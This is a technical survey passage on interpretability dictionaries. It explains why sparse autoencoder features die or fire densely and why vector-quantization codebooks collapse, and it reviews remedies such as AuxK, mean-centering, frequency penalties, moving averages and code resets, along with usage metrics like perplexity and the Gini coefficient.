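Gao and colleagues attribute most of their success in preventing dead features to combining AuxK with tied initialization, in which each encoder row starts out parallel to its decoder direction, so a feature initially responds to the direction it adds to the reconstruction. With both methods, almost no features were dead in most runs, and 7% were dead in the GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million features, compared with as many as 90% in the GPT-2 dictionary trained without either. Their recipe also started the bias near the center of the activations, so a mean offset probably doesn't explain the 90%.

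AuxK also worked well in *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which used SAEs to interpret a medical search system. On embeddings from a Gemini model, it cut the share of dead features from 29.4% to 0.4% at k = 64. At k = 128, it cut the number of dead features from 1,296 to 184 out of 9,216, or from 14% to 2%.

AuxK is less effective against a large offset because it applies a ReLU to the dead features, so those with negative pre-activations still get no gradient. In Simon and colleagues' experiments, AuxK didn't make the bias learn any faster, but it supported features that TopK wasn't selecting, so fewer of their pre-activations fell below zero. This made a large difference at γ between 10 and 20. At γ of 30 or more, most of the dead features had negative pre-activations from the start, so AuxK gave them no gradient.

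A very tight limit on firing can also keep an auxiliary loss from preventing dead features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic activations, found that dead features became more common in BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka SAEs at an L0 of 15, even with this loss. Many of these features still fired, but so rarely that they looked dead in the measurement window. The paper attributes this to the SAEs settling into poor solutions.

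### Changing the starting conditions

*Mean-centering* computes the center μ of a sample of activations and uses it as the starting value of the bias b, so the SAE does not have to learn μ during training. The pre-activation is then w·(x − μ), with no shift. Even without an auxiliary loss, almost no ESM3 features were then dead at the start of training, compared with 83% before centering. On AlphaFold3, centering lowered the initial dead share from 98% to less than 5%. At the end of training on the ESM3 layer, about 75% of features were dead in an ordinary SAE, 25% with AuxK and almost none with mean-centering.

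Bricken and colleagues had already centered their activations in 2023, but Anthropic's recipe of April 2024 started the biases at zero. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), Anthropic handles the shift differently. The team uses a sample of data to set each feature's initial encoder offset so that the feature fires on a fixed share of tokens. This share is 10,000/M for a dictionary of M features, or 1% with a million features. A feature that points away from μ gets a higher offset. The recipe also includes a small penalty that gives each feature a gradient on every token where it doesn't fire. The team found the penalty "extremely helpful" in reducing dead features, though it had not extensively tested every choice in the recipe.

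Centering still leaves many features dead when nearly all the variation lies along a few directions. In Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, 4 of the 4,096 principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most) account for 99% of the variance. Features aligned with those four have much more variable pre-activations than the others, so TopK nearly always selects them. With centering, 73% of Evo1 features were dead at the start of training, down from 96% without it, and about 58% were still dead at the end.

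*PCA whitening* gives the activations the same variance in every direction. It rotates the centered activations so that each axis is a principal component, then divides each axis by its standard deviation. In Simon and colleagues' tests, no features were dead at initialization on any model after whitening. The drawback is that whitening changes what the SAE learns to reconstruct. If one axis has a standard deviation of 100 and another of 0.1, an error of 1 on the first becomes 0.01 after whitening, while an error of 1 on the second becomes 10. Training therefore gives errors in low-variance directions more weight than it would without whitening, even though those directions may be mostly noise.

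*Active Subspace Initialization*, which Simon and colleagues take from a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues, changes the SAE's starting weights rather than the activations or the loss. It projects those weights onto the principal components with the most variance, so that every feature begins in a direction where the activations vary. According to Simon and colleagues, the method worked on attention outputs whose variance was spread over a thousand or more effective dimensions. On Evo1, one component still dominated at the usual setting of 768 components. Only a setting of 1 or 2 reduced the share of dead features, but every feature then starts on the same line or plane, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

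### Does revival add coverage?

A revived feature adds to coverage only if it matches a concept that no other feature matches. Simon and colleagues checked this on ESM3 with a list of 187 known biological concepts. They counted a concept as captured if at least one feature predicted it with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines precision and recall, so a high score requires a feature to find most instances of the concept with few false alarms.

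| Dictionary size | Concepts captured, ordinary SAE | Concepts captured, centered SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Centering the smallest SAE, which had 2,048 features, raised the number of concepts it captured from 61 to 100 out of 187. Quadrupling its size to 8,192 features without centering raised the number only to 73.

The list favors concepts that SAEs can find. The researchers chose the 187 concepts from 833 because an earlier protein model, ESM2, had shown at least moderate success on them. This selection affects the share of concepts captured more than it affects the comparison between the two kinds of SAE.

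Coverage can get worse even when fewer features are dead. Simon and colleagues also tried rescaling every ESM3 activation to a standard length without centering. The dead share fell from about 75% to about 20%, but the SAE captured fewer concepts than one trained on the unmodified activations. With centering, JumpReLU SAEs on AlphaFold3 and Evo1 had no dead features, but only because more than 640 features fired per token, when the target was 64.

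These concept counts come from one layer of a protein model that had a severe offset. A language model with few dead features has less to gain.

### Spikes on single tokens

The offset that causes these deaths is present on nearly every token. Language models also have *massive activations*, which are enormous values that appear in a few dimensions on only a few tokens, often the first token of a text. These barely affect γ. Suppose a dimension is 1,000 on one token in a thousand and zero on the rest. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 32, so on its own it would give a γ of 0.03. A dimension that stays near 1,000 on every token, with a standard deviation of 1, would give a γ of 1,000.

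Spikes can still cause deaths by spoiling the centering, because a few extreme tokens can drag the average far from most activations. On one ModernBERT layer, 55% of features were dead at the start without centering, and subtracting the ordinary average raised this to 89%. Simon and colleagues instead subtract the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, which a few extreme tokens barely move. This left no dead features on that layer.

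Massive activations create the dominant direction, described earlier, that makes explained variance misleading. Delisle and Tan found that these activations also produce a group of SAE features that are alive but differ from one training run to the next.

Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the SAE must reconstruct (6, 0). One feature along (1, 0) can do it with a strength of 6. Two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) can also do it with a strength of 5 each, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK only limits how many features fire, so it doesn't favor either solution if both fit within k. Each run therefore ends up with its own set of partly aligned features. Delisle and Tan call these features tiles and found 38 to 106 in each dictionary, about 1% of the live features. At most 2.6% of the tiles had a counterpart in another run.

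Tiles also look more important than they are. Researchers often rank features by how much the language model's predictions worsen when the feature is set to zero. Removing one of the two features in the example leaves (3, 4) or (3, −4) instead of (6, 0), which introduces a large error in a direction that had none. In five models with a dominant direction, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked features had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

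A penalty on strength favors the single aligned feature, which needs a total strength of 6 instead of 10. Adding such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features that recurred in another run from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and reconstruction barely changed.

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to remove the dominant direction from the activations, train the SAE on what remains, and add the direction back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred across runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the error outside the dominant direction by up to 33.9%, probably because it freed capacity. On tokens with massive activations, an ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features on that direction. Across the whole dictionary, however, only 44–68% of features recurred, so most of the disagreement between runs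 has another cause.

Preprocessing makes a large difference in published dictionaries. When Delisle and Tan ran Qwen-Scope on unfiltered text, its unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically about 99 times its overall unexplained share. The Qwen Team had excluded extreme activations from training. When Delisle and Tan similarly filtered out about 0.8% of activations, the two shares became almost equal.

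## Uneven use and features that are always on

A few elements of a dictionary can still account for almost all of its use even when it has no dead features. Suppose a codebook has four codes and each token is assigned one of them. If the first code is assigned to 97% of tokens and each of the others to 1%, utilization is 100%, the same as if all four were used equally often.

### Measures of unevenness

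*Perplexity* tells the two cases apart. If p_k is the share of tokens assigned to code k, the entropy of usage is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K)

and perplexity is e^H. With shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, H is 0.168 and perplexity is about 1.18. With equal shares, H is ln 4 and perplexity is 4. Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026), in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, interpret perplexity as the effective number of codes in use. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, pair it with utilization because utilization can't measure how far a codebook has collapsed.

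The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure income inequality, is based on the Lorenz curve. This curve plots the cumulative share of tokens against the cumulative share of codes, with the codes sorted from least to most used. In the example, the least-used 75% of codes account for 3% of tokens. Even usage would give a straight diagonal line, and the Gini coefficient is twice the area between that line and the curve. It ranges from 0 for even usage to 1 − 1/K when one of the K codes accounts for all tokens.

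| Usage of the codes | Utilization | Perplexity | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 100% | 1.18 | 0.72 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% and four dead codes | 50% | 1.18 | 0.86 |

Adding dead codes raises the Gini coefficient but leaves perplexity unchanged, because a code with a share of zero adds nothing to the entropy.

A *rank-frequency curve* shows how usage is distributed in more detail than a single number can. It plots each element's frequency against its rank, with the most used element first and usually with logarithmic scales on both axes. The curve can distinguish, for example, between two dictionaries that both have a perplexity of 10, one in which ten codes are used equally often and another in which one code dominates and thousands of others fire occasionally.

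### Applying perplexity to an SAE

Perplexity suits a codebook that picks one code per token, because the shares add up to 1 and the entropy is the average information in the choice of code. In the 97% example, the entropy is 0.24 bits per token, compared with 2 bits for even usage.

An SAE fires many features at once, so its firing frequencies add up to L0 instead of 1. Before calculating perplexity, a researcher has to choose whether to measure each feature's share of total firings or of total strength. Suppose feature A fires on every token at strength 1, while features B and C each fire on 10% of tokens at strength 20. A accounts for 83% of the firings, which gives a perplexity of 1.76. But it accounts for only 20% of the total strength, with 40% each for B and C, which gives a perplexity of 2.87. If the features' directions differ in length, each strength must be multiplied by the length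 of its direction before calculating shares of strength.

Neither version of perplexity measures information as perplexity does for a codebook that selects one code per token. Two features that always fire together count as two, even though the second adds no information. If exactly 50 features fire on every token, no feature can have more than 2% of the firings, so perplexity based on firings can't fall below 50, even if the same 50 features fire every time. A single always-on feature would barely affect this perplexity. The same problem arises with Tamkin and colleagues' codebooks, which select several codes per token. For these dictionaries, the frequency histogram or rank-frequency curve is more informative.

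### Is even use the right target?

Fang and colleagues treat the total number of codes as the ideal perplexity, which means every code is used equally often. This makes sense if the goal is accurate reconstruction. They cite a theorem about very large codebooks which implies that, in a space with many dimensions, the density of codes in the best codebook roughly matches the density of the data. A region with ten times as much data gets about ten times as many codes, so each code handles a similar share of the data.

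Reyhanian and Wiskott found a similar pattern in codebooks trained on photographs. Each change they tested to reduce unused codes lowered the reconstruction error and made usage more even. One change also quadrupled the number of codes, so more even usage may not explain all of the improvement.

Using all codes equally often is a worse target for coverage, because some concepts occur far more often than others. Suppose a codebook picks one of 1,000 codes per token and uses each on 0.1% of tokens. A word that makes up 5% of the text would need at least 50 codes. A concept that occurs on one token in 100,000 could account for at most 1% of any code's uses, so no code could be specific to it.

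Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common word occurs about 1/r times as often as the most common one. If concepts are distributed similarly, a faithful dictionary should be used very unevenly. A codebook of 32,768 codes whose usage followed Zipf's law exactly would have a perplexity of about 1,500, less than 5% of the maximum. Its Gini coefficient would be 0.82, higher than the 0.72 of the four-code example, even though the codebook would have no defect. Gini coefficients are therefore hard to compare between dictionaries of very different sizes.

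There is some evidence that SAE features follow a Zipfian distribution. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 32,768 features on document-search models. Across a large collection of text, the features' rank-frequency curve was roughly Zipfian, with a group of extremely common features at the top and a flatter decline than for words. They also ranked documents by applying BM25, a standard search formula that gives rare terms more weight, to the features. For the search model Contriever, this raised the average score on 15 benchmarks from 0.415 with the model's own scoring to 0.474. For the stronger GTE-ModernColBERT, it lowered the score from 0.547 to 0.500.

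These results suggest that the rare features carry useful distinctions. They can't establish how often the underlying concepts occur, because the frequencies come from the dictionary itself.

Extreme skew can still waste capacity. The four-code codebook replaces 97% of its tokens with the same vector, which erases every difference among them. Little is lost if those tokens have nearly identical activations, but otherwise it would be better to divide them among more codes. These cases can be distinguished by measuring reconstruction error on the tokens assigned to the dominant code, but not by measuring perplexity. Fang and colleagues likewise treat reconstruction error as the more basic target. According to their theory, minimizing it leads to full utilization, but full utilization doesn't guarantee a low error.

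A dominant SAE feature loses less information because its strength can vary from token to token. Even if the feature fires on every token, its strength could record something useful, such as how far the token is from the start of the text.

### Features that are always on

In many SAEs, a small group of features fires on a large share of tokens. The previous section described one cause, an activation offset that pushes some features above zero on every token. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) investigated whether such features also reflect something meaningful in the language model. They called a feature dense if it fired on more than 10% of tokens, and mainly studied SAEs with about 16,000 features on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

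Their main test removed the dense features' directions and checked whether new dense features appeared:

1. Train an SAE on activations from layer 25 and find its dense features.
2. Delete from the activations everything that lies in the space spanned by those features' directions.
3. Train a new SAE on what remains.
4. As a control, repeat the process with an equal number of features that aren't dense.

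The new SAE learned almost no dense features, while the control still learned many. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense features, which distinguishes them from the ultralow-density features that Bricken and colleagues found.

This is good evidence that dense features depend on particular directions in the activations, and that training would not produce them from just any data. But a direction could pass the test without carrying any information about the text. For example, if the activations have a constant offset, deleting its direction would remove the features that respond to it. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop abstract that reports a similar experiment, found that dense features are unusually similar to the SAE's bias vector, so some of them may help reconstruct the average activation.

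### Why dense features come in pairs

Sun and colleagues also found that most dense features have a partner pointing in nearly the opposite direction. They scored each pair of features by multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder rows by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, then took each feature's highest score. Nearly opposite features score high because both cosines are negative. For example, two cosines of −0.95 give a product of 0.90. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Two nearly identical features would also score high, but they checked for such pairs and found none.

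Dorrell (2026) showed in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that such pairs follow from the way SAEs are trained. An SAE feature can't have a negative strength, so a quantity that varies in both directions from the bias needs two features. Suppose a quantity takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often. The total strength is lowest when the bias is at the median, 0. One feature then represents 1 and 2, the other represents −1 and −2, and each fires on 40% of tokens.

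If the values are instead 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, the median is also the minimum, and one feature is enough. In general, when the sparsity penalty is small, a quantity gets one feature if it is above its minimum less than half the time, and two otherwise. Either way, no feature fires on more than half of the tokens. According to Dorrell, this matches the dense features that Sun and colleagues observed, and the pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative strengths. The proof covers only a single quantity and the original penalty on strength, so it is a simplified model of a real SAE.

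On this account, both sides of the dispute are partly right. The activations do contain quantities that are rarely zero, but the SAE's design splits each into two features. Anyone counting features should therefore treat each pair as one quantity.

Individual dense features may not be the natural units either. The workshop abstract reports that these features change with the random starting point, while the space they span is stable. If two quantities are present on nearly every token, an SAE can reconstruct them about as well from mixtures of the two as from separate features, and training for sparsity does little to separate them.

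### What dense features do

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features into six roles, using an automatic test for each:

| Role | What the feature tracks | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | A main idea of the current text, which differs between texts | Over 75% of steering changes go the expected way |
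| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | Over 0.2 of the encoder row's length lies in the 10 weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a first letter |
| Meaningful word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
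| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Context-binding features seem to represent different things in different texts. In one text, a pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference. To test this, the researchers steered the model by adding one feature's direction to its activations while it wrote a continuation. Another language model then judged which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 most successful pairs, it rated only 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53–80% when they came from other texts. A feature like this can't match any entry on a fixed list of concepts, so a coverage test would miss it even if the language model relies on it.

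There is also causal evidence that the model uses some nullspace features. Removing one pair of these features made the model's predictions more confident, but the effect was much smaller when the researchers froze the scaling step before the model's output. The model therefore seems to use this direction to regulate its confidence.

The evidence for the other roles is mostly correlational, and the principal-component label describes a feature's direction but not its meaning. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they explained less than half of the dense features, and that some of the rest may be noisy combinations of rarer features. Their experiments support the claim in the paper's title for only some dense features.

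### Penalizing frequent features

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a less favorable view in research notes from 2025. They described features that fire on more than about 10% of tokens as often uninterpretable, and traced them to a gap in the usual sparsity penalty for JumpReLU SAEs. That penalty depends on L0, which is unaffected by how evenly the firings are spread across features. For example, a dictionary of 1,000 features that each fire on 1% of tokens has an L0 of 10. If 10 of those features each fired on 50% of tokens and the other 990 on about 0.5%, L0 would still be 10 and the penalty would be the same.

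Their remedy adds a term that grows with the square of each feature's frequency. If pᵢ is the frequency of feature i and p₀ is a chosen threshold, a penalty of this kind is

λ · Σ pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/p₀)

With p₀ at 10%, the penalty is 1.1 times the ordinary one for a feature that fires on 1% of tokens and 6 times for a feature that fires on 50%. The total penalty rises from 10λ to 11λ for the even dictionary and from 10λ to about 35λ for the uneven one.

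The researchers kept the ordinary term because a purely squared penalty evens out how often features are used. For a given average frequency, it minimizes the variance of the frequencies. They note that this leaves a dictionary with neither very rare nor very frequent features.

In tests on Gemma 2 9B with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the new penalty largely eliminated the frequent features and barely changed the rest of the histogram. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty but compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

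The effect on interpretability depends on how researchers average the scores. Suppose the 990 rarer features in the uneven dictionary score 0.8 and the 10 frequent ones score 0.1. The plain average is 0.79, but the 10 frequent features account for half of all firings, so an average weighted by frequency is 0.45. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting the weighted average too, because it reflects the interpretability of the features active on a typical token. The new penalty tended to beat the standard one on the weighted average, although Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0. The plain averages showed no clear pattern.

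The team was unsure whether this was an improvement, because the penalty might only split one uninterpretable feature into several less frequent ones that are just as uninterpretable. A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the notes about this method, argued that the penalty could break up directions the language model actually uses. One of the researchers replied that an ad hoc training method is acceptable if the evaluation measures what matters, but the reader doubted that automatic interpretability scores measure it. Sun and colleagues' experiments strengthen the reader's objection, since at least some of the features the penalty suppresses have identifiable functions.

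Google DeepMind nevertheless used a version of the penalty for all the dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. McDougall and colleagues report that an aggressive setting eliminated every feature with a frequency above 10%, and that the more frequent of the remaining features were slightly less interpretable than the rest. Because the penalty suppresses always-on features, their absence from these dictionaries is not evidence that Gemma 3 lacks dense quantities.

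The penalty may also reduce coverage of common concepts. The suite also uses Matryoshka training, which *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a LessWrong post, recommends for finding general, frequent concepts such as parts of speech. Nouns make up well over 10% of English text, so a single feature that fired on every noun would exceed the limit. A dictionary trained under an aggressive penalty would have to split nouns among several features or leave some out.

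## Codebook collapse

Codebooks can also collapse, meaning that after training only a small part of the codes are in use, and those few have to represent every activation. When Fang and colleagues trained ordinary codebooks on ImageNet photographs, roughly 400 to 450 codes were in use at the end, whether the codebook had 16,384, 50,000 or 100,000 codes.

### The feedback loop

Standard training assigns each activation to the nearest code, then moves that code toward the activation. A code that is not the nearest to any activation stays where it is. Suppose the activations are the numbers 0, 1, 4 and 5, and two codes start at 4 and 10. All four activations are closer to 4, so training moves that code to their average, 2.5, which leaves a mean squared error of 4.25. Codes at 0.5 and 4.5 would cut the error to 0.25, but the code at 10 never moves because it is never the nearest.

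Training can also leave an unused code farther from the vectors being matched to codes. Many systems first pass each activation through an encoder, which they train together with the codebook. A term called the commitment loss pulls the encoder's outputs toward their assigned codes. If it pulled the four outputs halfway to 2.5, the highest would drop from 5 to 3.75, farther from the unused code at 10. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) varied the weight of this loss in codebooks of 400 codes trained on the language model RoBERTa. On movie reviews, perplexity (the effective number of codes in use) was 210 at a weight of 0.1 and 24 at a weight of 1.

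Collapse also makes the encoder harder to train. A small change in an activation usually doesn't change which code is nearest, so the assignment step has no useful gradient. Most systems work around this with the straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient at the chosen code back to the encoder's output. Fang and colleagues show that the error in the copied gradient is at most the distance between the output and its code, multiplied by a measure of how sharply the loss curves. This bound is large when only a few codes are in use, because outputs are then far from their codes.

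An unused code resembles a dead SAE feature, most closely one that never makes the top k, since neither gets a gradient from the reconstruction loss. Training tends to revive such a feature by lowering the strengths of the ones that fire, but a code has no strength to lower. Even when a codebook collapses, every activation still gets a code, whereas a ReLU SAE may have no active features on some tokens.

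Starting positions affect whether codes and SAE features get used. Fang and colleagues drew data points from one disk and codes from another, then counted assignments without any training. With the disks far apart, 2% of the codes received at least one point and perplexity was 3.8. With the disks in the same place, every code received at least one point and perplexity was 345. The gap between the disks acts like the activation offset that leaves SAE features dead before training.

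### Few codes, evenly used

A recommender system shows why it takes both utilization and perplexity to describe a collapse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Residual Quantization for Robust Semantic IDs in Recommendation*, compared ways of describing more than 15 million short videos with three codes each. The first code approximates a video's vector, the second approximates the error left by the first, and the third approximates what still remains. Each code comes from its own codebook of 4,096. The worst collapse was in the first codebook:

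| Training of the first codebook | Active codes | Perplexity | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 512 | 481 | 0.899 |
| With moving averages and dead-code revival | 4,096 | 3,872 | 0.184 |

A Gini coefficient of 0.90 suggests that a few codes dominate. But if 512 of 4,096 codes were used equally often and the rest never, the Gini coefficient would already be 0.875. If s is the share of codes that are active and g is the Gini coefficient among those codes alone, the overall figure is

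Gini = 1 − s(1 − g)

The codebook was truncated, but the surviving codes were used almost equally often. With s at 12.5%, g is about 0.19, almost the same as in the repaired codebook. The perplexity is 481, which is 94% of the value that perfectly even use of the 512 surviving codes would give.

Converting to bits shows how much capacity is lost to dead codes and how much to uneven use of the live ones. A codebook of 4,096 codes can carry 12 bits per item, but the 512 live codes can carry only 9, so dead codes account for a loss of 3 bits. The perplexity of 481 corresponds to 8.91 bits, so uneven use accounts for only another 0.09.

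Wang and colleagues blame the long tail of the data. They say popular items dominate the updates and draw codes toward dense regions. That may be right, but 512 is 2⁹, so a setting in the training software is also a plausible cause.

The opposite pattern occurs in image models. Fang and colleagues compared two codebooks of 4,096 codes on the same image features. One, trained with moving averages, used 99.9% of its codes but had a perplexity of only 1,807. The other, an ordinary codebook, used 38% of its codes and had a perplexity of 1,300. The first had a slightly worse reconstruction error, 0.321 compared with 0.305.

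Full use of a codebook didn't guarantee better results in the recommender either. Wang and colleagues searched for related videos using reconstructed vectors and compared the hit rate with that of the original vectors. The collapsed system kept 56% of the original hit rate in the top 20 results, and the repaired one kept 66%. A third system, which clustered the original vectors directly, used all 4,096 codes in its first codebook but also kept 56%, although it used its third codebook less evenly than the collapsed system did.

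### The main language-model study

Tamkin and colleagues insert codebooks into a trained language model after its attention heads, its MLP layers (the feedforward part of each layer), or both. They then finetune the whole model to predict the next token. A second, equally weighted loss penalizes the squared distance between each codebook's input and output. Without it, the codes could keep growing, because they are selected by cosine similarity, which ignores length. This loss adjusts only the codes, and only the chosen codes get gradients, so the feedback loop can operate.

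Their test task is the 100-state machine described in the first section. Each state leads to ten others, each with a probability of 10%, and the model sees one digit at a time, so 18, 00, 39 becomes 1 8 0 0 3 9. The model has four layers, each with four attention heads and an MLP. In the version they analyzed most closely, all 20 of these components had a codebook of 10,000 codes, and each codebook selected one code per token. After training, they counted the codes that fired at least once on 10,240 test sequences of 128 digits:

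| Layer | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 45 | 41 | 49 | 11 |
| Second | 293 | 367 | 657 | 460 | 1,027 |
| Third | 1,482 | 3,071 | 1,103 | 1,499 | 943 |
| Fourth | 690 | 282 | 315 | 1,233 | 247 |

Of the 200,000 codes, 13,855 (6.9%) were live. Rare inputs probably don't explain why the others were not, because the sample contains about 1.3 million digits, and each of the 686 combinations of a state and the digit after it occurs about 950 times on average.

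The first MLP layer has the fewest live codes of any codebook in the model, with 11 and a utilization of 0.11%. Its codes track single tokens, and the task has only ten digits, so 11 codes are enough to give each digit its own. The codebook may not have been able to use more. In this architecture, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current digit, without any context from attention. It therefore produces about as many different activations as there are different tokens, and each activation selects a single code.

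A low count of live codes means something different in the fourth MLP layer. When each token selects one code, the number of concepts with separate codes can't exceed the number of live codes. The 100 states and 686 combinations make 786 concepts to distinguish, so with 247 live codes, at most 247 of them can have their own. Tamkin and colleagues found that codes in the later layers were more likely to be shared, and that states sharing a code tended to have similar predictions for the next digit. The model may therefore be discarding distinctions it no longer needs. A coverage test based on the 100 states would still count the merged states as missing.

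Most codes end up dead, but Tamkin and colleagues report that starting with fewer codes lowered accuracy. They suggest that the surplus codes play some role in training. One possible reason is that a larger codebook has more starting positions, so each group of activations is more likely to have a code nearby. The surplus codes can be deleted after training, which would change nothing on the test sample.

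These counts come from a weakened model. The original model produced valid transitions between states 96.8% of the time, but the version in the table did so 63.7% of the time. With codebooks only on the attention heads, and still one code per token, the rate was 96.4%. With codebooks throughout, the model needed 128 codes per token, from codebooks of 20,000 codes each, to reach 95.8%.

The codes affect the model's behavior. Replacing the codes for one state with those for another throughout the MLP layers shifted the predictions almost entirely to the new state. Changing the codes in only one MLP layer had much less effect.

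They also trained codebooks on ordinary text, using a 21-million-parameter model of children's stories and a 410-million-parameter model of Wikipedia articles. In the stories model, a few codes fired extremely often and many hardly fired at all, in a roughly Zipfian pattern. Some codes had clear topics. Activating eight codes related to dragons raised the share of generated stories that mentioned a dragon from 2.5% to 65%.

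Codes for a topic don't always fire on the obvious word. One code for fighting fired on "the" but not on the word "quarrel" next to it, perhaps because the model stores information about a word at neighboring tokens. A coverage test that checked only words about fighting could miss this code.

### How much information a codebook can carry

If a codebook has C codes and each token selects k different ones, the number of possible selections is "C choose k". The codebook can therefore transmit at most

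capacity = log₂(C choose k) bits per token

Tamkin and colleagues calculate that specifying which codes are active in a codebook of 10,000 takes 14 bits for one code, 91 bits for eight and 804 bits for 100, rounding up. An activation of 1,024 numbers stored at 4 bits each takes 4,096 bits, so even 100 codes form a tight bottleneck.

Dead codes can't transmit anything, so counting only the live ones gives a more realistic estimate of capacity. The first column of results below uses the live counts from the state-machine model. The second gives the capacity if codebooks with the same number of live codes selected eight per token.

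| Codes counted | k = 1 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 91.0 bits |
| 3,071 live (largest attention head) | 11.6 bits | 77.4 bits |
| 1,027 live (second MLP layer) | 10.0 bits | 64.7 bits |
| 11 live (first MLP layer) | 3.5 bits | 7.4 bits |

Because of the logarithm, capacity falls slowly as codes die. A codebook that loses 90% of its codes loses about 3.3 bits per selected code, which is only 29% of its capacity at k = 8. Capacity is an upper limit, reached only if every possible selection is equally common. In the first MLP layer, identifying one of ten equally common digits takes 3.3 bits, so a capacity of 3.5 bits is enough.

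### Codebooks on unmodified language models

More recent work leaves the language model fixed, which avoids the damage that finetuning did to the state-machine model. Garg and colleagues take activations from a lower layer (layer 8 in RoBERTa), assign each word to one code, and train a decoder to reconstruct the activations of a higher layer (layer 12). The same word can get different codes in different contexts. For example, "entertainment" in a negative movie review got a code whose words came mostly from negative reviews, but in a positive review it got one whose words came mostly from positive reviews.

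To test whether the codes matter, the researchers find the word that most influenced the model's prediction and remove the direction of its code from the representation of the sentence. They then check how well a classifier trained on unaltered representations performs on the altered ones. With RoBERTa on movie reviews, accuracy before removal was 88%.

| Codebook size | Perplexity | Perplexity ÷ size | Accuracy after removal |
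|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 60% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 6.7% |
| 400 | 139 | 35% | 6.1% |
| 800 | 168 | 21% | 12.1% |
| 1,200 | 185 | 15% | 10.0% |

The paper labels the third column "utilization", but it isn't the share of live codes, which could be much higher. Enlarging the codebook 24-fold increased the effective number of codes only about sixfold. The extra codes had little effect on the removal test, and the researchers chose 400 codes.

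Random guessing would be right about half the time on this task, so an accuracy of 6% means removing the direction reversed most predictions instead of just erasing information. The classifier clearly depends on this direction, but the result doesn't show that the code represents one well-defined concept.

In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) used a simpler design that reconstructs the same layer it reads. They trained codebooks of 400 codes on the last layer of several language models, then grouped the tokens assigned to each code. One group contained the names of baseball players, and another contained words such as "clinical", "cancer" and "vaccine". In six tests on a Qwen model and a Gemma model, 397 to 399 of the 400 codes were assigned tokens, so almost none were dead. This count doesn't measure how evenly the codes were used or how many concepts in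 the text had no code.

### Moving averages and resets

Yu and colleagues update their codes with moving averages instead of gradients. Each code keeps a running count n of the encoder outputs assigned to it and a running sum m of those outputs. After each batch:

n ← λn + (1 − λ) × (number of outputs assigned)

m ← λm + (1 − λ) × (sum of those outputs)

code = m / n

They set λ to 0.99. Suppose a code's running count n is 20 and its running sum m is 40, so the code is at m/n = 2. If the next batch assigns it 20 outputs with an average of 3, n stays at 20, m rises to 40.2 and the code moves to 2.01. If the batch assigns it no outputs, n falls to 19.8 and m to 39.6, so the code stays at 2. Moving averages therefore can't revive an unused code by themselves, but they can help codes stay in use by making them follow their data more steadily.

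Fang and colleagues measured the effect of several remedies in image models. These are their results on ImageNet with 16,384 codes:

| Method | Utilization | Perplexity | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.5% | 361 | 0.0294 |
| Moving averages | 14.5% | 1,862 | 0.0267 |
| Online resets | 22.2% | 1,466 | 0.0273 |
| Distribution matching | 100% | 15,539 | 0.0242 |

Online resets repeatedly move little-used codes toward current data. They kept more codes in use than moving averages did, but usage was less even and reconstruction was slightly worse. With 100,000 codes, both methods used less than 5% of the codebook.

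Yu and colleagues combine moving averages with a reset rule:

1. Count how many training steps in a row each code has gone without an assignment.
2. Treat a code as dead after 100 such steps.
3. Find the encoder outputs in the current batch that are farthest from their assigned codes.
4. Move dead codes to those outputs, at most two per step.

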